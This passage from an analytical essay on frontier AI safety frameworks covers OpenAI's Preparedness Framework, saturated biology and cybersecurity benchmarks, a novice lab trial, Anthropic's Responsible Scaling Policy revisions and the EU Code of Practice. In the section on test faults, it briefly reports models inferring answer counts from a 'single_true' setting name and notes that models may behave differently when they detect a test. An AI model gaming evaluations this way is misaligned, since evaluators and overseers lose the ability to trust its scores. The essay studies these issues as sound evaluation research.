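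OpenAI's written rules lagged somewhat behind events. The 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, when Astra was already under suspicion. The September system card still uses the 2025 definitions. OpenAI stopped the work that failed its new security rules and continued the work that met them. That may have been safe enough, but it was a looser response than the one OpenAI had committed to.

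### When every new model crosses the threshold

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that the score no longer separates them. A screening test can become saturated long before any model scores 100%. If every new model scores far above the indicative threshold, the test has the same problem as the arsenic limit in Ohio, which every soil sample exceeded.

Astra's results on the four tests for High biological capability show how far this has gone:

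| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that is rarely written down | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra crossed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI is treating it as High. OpenAI suspects that the last two tests in the table are saturated or close to it, and may retire both.

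The third test also shows how much a score can depend on one cautious assumption. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16. OpenAI can't know how Astra would have answered those 16, so it counts them as correct, which raises the score from well below the threshold to well above it. This assumption is sensible for a screen, but OpenAI found that Astra refuses more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes most of the apparent jump in scores to that. As safety training improves, the adjusted score will tend to rise even if models are no better at biology.

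Cybersecurity tests have become obsolete even faster. OpenAI retired the two it had used for the High threshold because models had saturated them. Astra then scored 100% on a replacement, ExploitBench, at the lowest effort setting that OpenAI tried. ExploitBench tests whether a model can produce working attacks on 41 known flaws in a browser component, and some of Astra's success probably came from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and exploited that one instead.

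OpenAI therefore built a fresh version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than Sol on this too, and found two zero-days in the process. Another new benchmark tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol, so the benchmark has almost no room left to measure improvement. On a set of 22 harder challenges modelled on OpenAI's own systems, Astra solved ten and Sol solved one.

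Harder tests make the differences between models visible again, but someone has to decide which score should cause alarm. OpenAI now uses four prediction tasks to assess whether a model reaches its Critical threshold in biology, three of them new and based on unpublished experiments. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four. On one, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and Sol had scored 0.529. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary. It set those for the three new tasks using internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that this was difficult.

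New tests can also have faults. OpenAI retired one biology task partly because some versions of the model had inferred how many correct answers to look for from the phrase "single_true" in the name of a setting they could read. OpenAI also dropped an older set of AI research questions after finding that some were impossible to answer under test conditions. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

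### Novices in a laboratory

The High threshold in biology is about whether a model gives real help to a beginner, which a written test measures only indirectly. For a direct test, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices in the summer of 2025 to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They attempted tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus.

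Only 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core set of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, but no single difference was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

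The trial is good evidence that a model's high benchmark scores don't translate directly into laboratory success for beginners who use it. Models by then were already doing well on written biology tests, yet the AI group had no clear lead. A person who gets excellent advice can still contaminate a dish, or may not know which question to ask.

It is much weaker evidence that AI makes no difference. The percentages for the core tasks correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. If AI had really doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have shown a significant difference less than a third of the time. A doubling would matter a great deal if the task were dangerous. The result also applies only to beginners using mid-2025 models, and Astra came out more than a year later.

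The quick and slow tests both leave the main question open, for different reasons. OpenAI still treats Astra as High because of the quick tests, and acknowledges that further laboratory studies might change that. This seems like the right way to handle the conflict. A more detailed study should be able to overturn a cautious result, but only if it is large enough to detect the effect and tests a model like the one being assessed.

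### Anthropic's two tiers

For over a year, Anthropic had one of the clearest tiered schemes in the industry. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a preliminary assessment determined whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two triggers was enough:

- The model's results on automated tests had improved as much as they would from a fourfold increase in training compute.
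- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and in ways of using models had accumulated.

The official in charge of the policy could also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. Otherwise, no more testing was necessary.

Anthropic compared each new model with the last fully assessed one, so a series of small improvements could add up to trigger a full assessment. Suppose that each new model improves on its predecessor by the equivalent of 1.5 times the compute. The fourth new model would reach the fourfold trigger, because 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 5.1. If Anthropic had compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, none would ever have reached it. The limit on total dismissed risk serves a similar purpose for nuclear plants.

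In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to do four things:

1. Map the most likely and most damaging ways to misuse the model, and argue that it had left out no important one.
2. Run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.
3. Show that people with an attacker's resources couldn't get those skills out of it, even with the safety training removed.
4. Forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round.

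It aimed to finish in about a month. If it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, apply stricter safeguards, and check that the model didn't need the next level up.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a round of testing every three months. According to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026), one round finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company extended the interval to six months in October 2024, after finding that the shorter interval led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

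### Why Anthropic replaced them

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. According to its announcement of version 3 (2026), its models now did well on most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial and found the results ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

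Something similar happened with AI research. That month Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the relevant threshold, which was the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. But it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so that less would depend on that judgement.

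The old scheme covered this situation by treating any model that Anthropic couldn't clear as over the threshold. That worked while the next level of safeguards was manageable, as Anthropic found with the stricter set it introduced in May 2025. But it came to think that a single company might be unable to meet the higher levels. It cited a RAND report stating that security against the most capable states is not currently possible. It also argued that pausing alone could let less careful developers set the pace, and that governments had been slow to act.

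Version 3 replaces the two tiers with Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones. The reports are closer to a real risk assessment than a capability test is, because they describe what the models can do, how they could cause harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

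Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still has triggers, but they are less strict. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and the policy no longer includes the fourfold figure.

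The fixed schedule has the same advantage as the ten-yearly review of the Army's dams, but the gaps between reports can be fairly long by AI standards. A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If a model is released just after that date and is only slightly stronger than its predecessors, its first Risk Report could come about seven months later, though it would have a system card in the meantime.

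Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. Two of the revisions changed the threshold for automated AI research, which the company says has been hard to define. Under the July wording, the pace of AI progress does not put a model over the threshold if that pace is steady only because AI tools are making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Another revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, request an outside review.

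### Broken promise or better incentive

Much of the criticism concerns what happens after an alarming result. The earlier policy was a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and many people took it as a promise to pause if necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change broke promises many people had relied on in important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's essay recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

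Karnofsky accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise, and that the company is responsible for that impression. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, and thinks some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an essay by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, explains how the old rules could distort the assessment. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a problem for any tiered method, because the organisation that scores the first tier often also pays for the second. A footnote in the old policy also let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was going ahead without similar ones.

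Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to accept it because they think an honest account of the constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. But they worry that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the added openness. They object, too, that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

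The incentive argument seems right, but it makes the last objection more serious. If the company no longer has to do much about an alarming finding, the finding is useful mainly to outsiders, who need some way to check it. The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. A separate yearly review by a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were correct. By contrast, inspectors at US nuclear plants could pick any dismissal and ask to see the reasoning behind it.

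### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms that could spread through society. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice whose safety and security chapter explains how to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

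The Commission's text describes two depths of assessment. Throughout a model's life, developers carry out "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they define in advance. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or what tools it has. These quick checks don't have to meet the Code's detailed standards for rigour. If a quick check, monitoring or a serious incident raises concerns, the developer has to widen or deepen the assessment, or carry out a full one.

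A full assessment is compulsory before a model goes on the market. The developer must also repeat it if there are reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for instance because new tools have made the model more capable. It has four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
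2. Analyse each one, using tests of the model, other evidence, and an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again from step 1.

The Code also requires developers to write a suitable number of scenarios, in suitable detail, for every risk they identify. This requirement goes further than a list of capability thresholds, because a scenario has to describe how the harm would come about. SaferAI's cyber models show how detailed such work can get, but the Code does not require that much detail. It accepts estimates in words or numbers, even those from a risk matrix.

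In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how it meets these rules and a similar Californian law. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Its "risk tiers" are levels of danger, not levels of analysis. In this document, OpenAI accepts that some quick tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score doesn't prove it has. OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out.

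Under the same document, OpenAI has to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. These conditions serve the same purpose as the "reopen if" line in a good dismissal record. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a stronger model is due within a month, or if the model counts as no less safe than one it has already assessed.

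Two parts of OpenAI's version are less developed than the Code seems to intend. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter-touch evaluations, and gives only two examples of trigger points: the release of an updated model, and a reason to believe the risk has changed. The second is hard to apply, because a quick check is partly meant to find out whether the risk has changed. OpenAI is also still at an early stage in assessing harmful manipulation, one of the four compulsory risks. It argues that monitoring after release suits many of these harms better than testing beforehand. That may be true of an influence campaign, which is visible mainly in how people use a model, but it means the full assessment before release provides little information about manipulation.

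The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate models could matter more than the fines, because the Code lets developers set the trigger points and most of the thresholds. An outside evaluator could fully assess a model that a developer's quick tests had cleared, which is how researchers found the errors in pesticide and fisheries screening.
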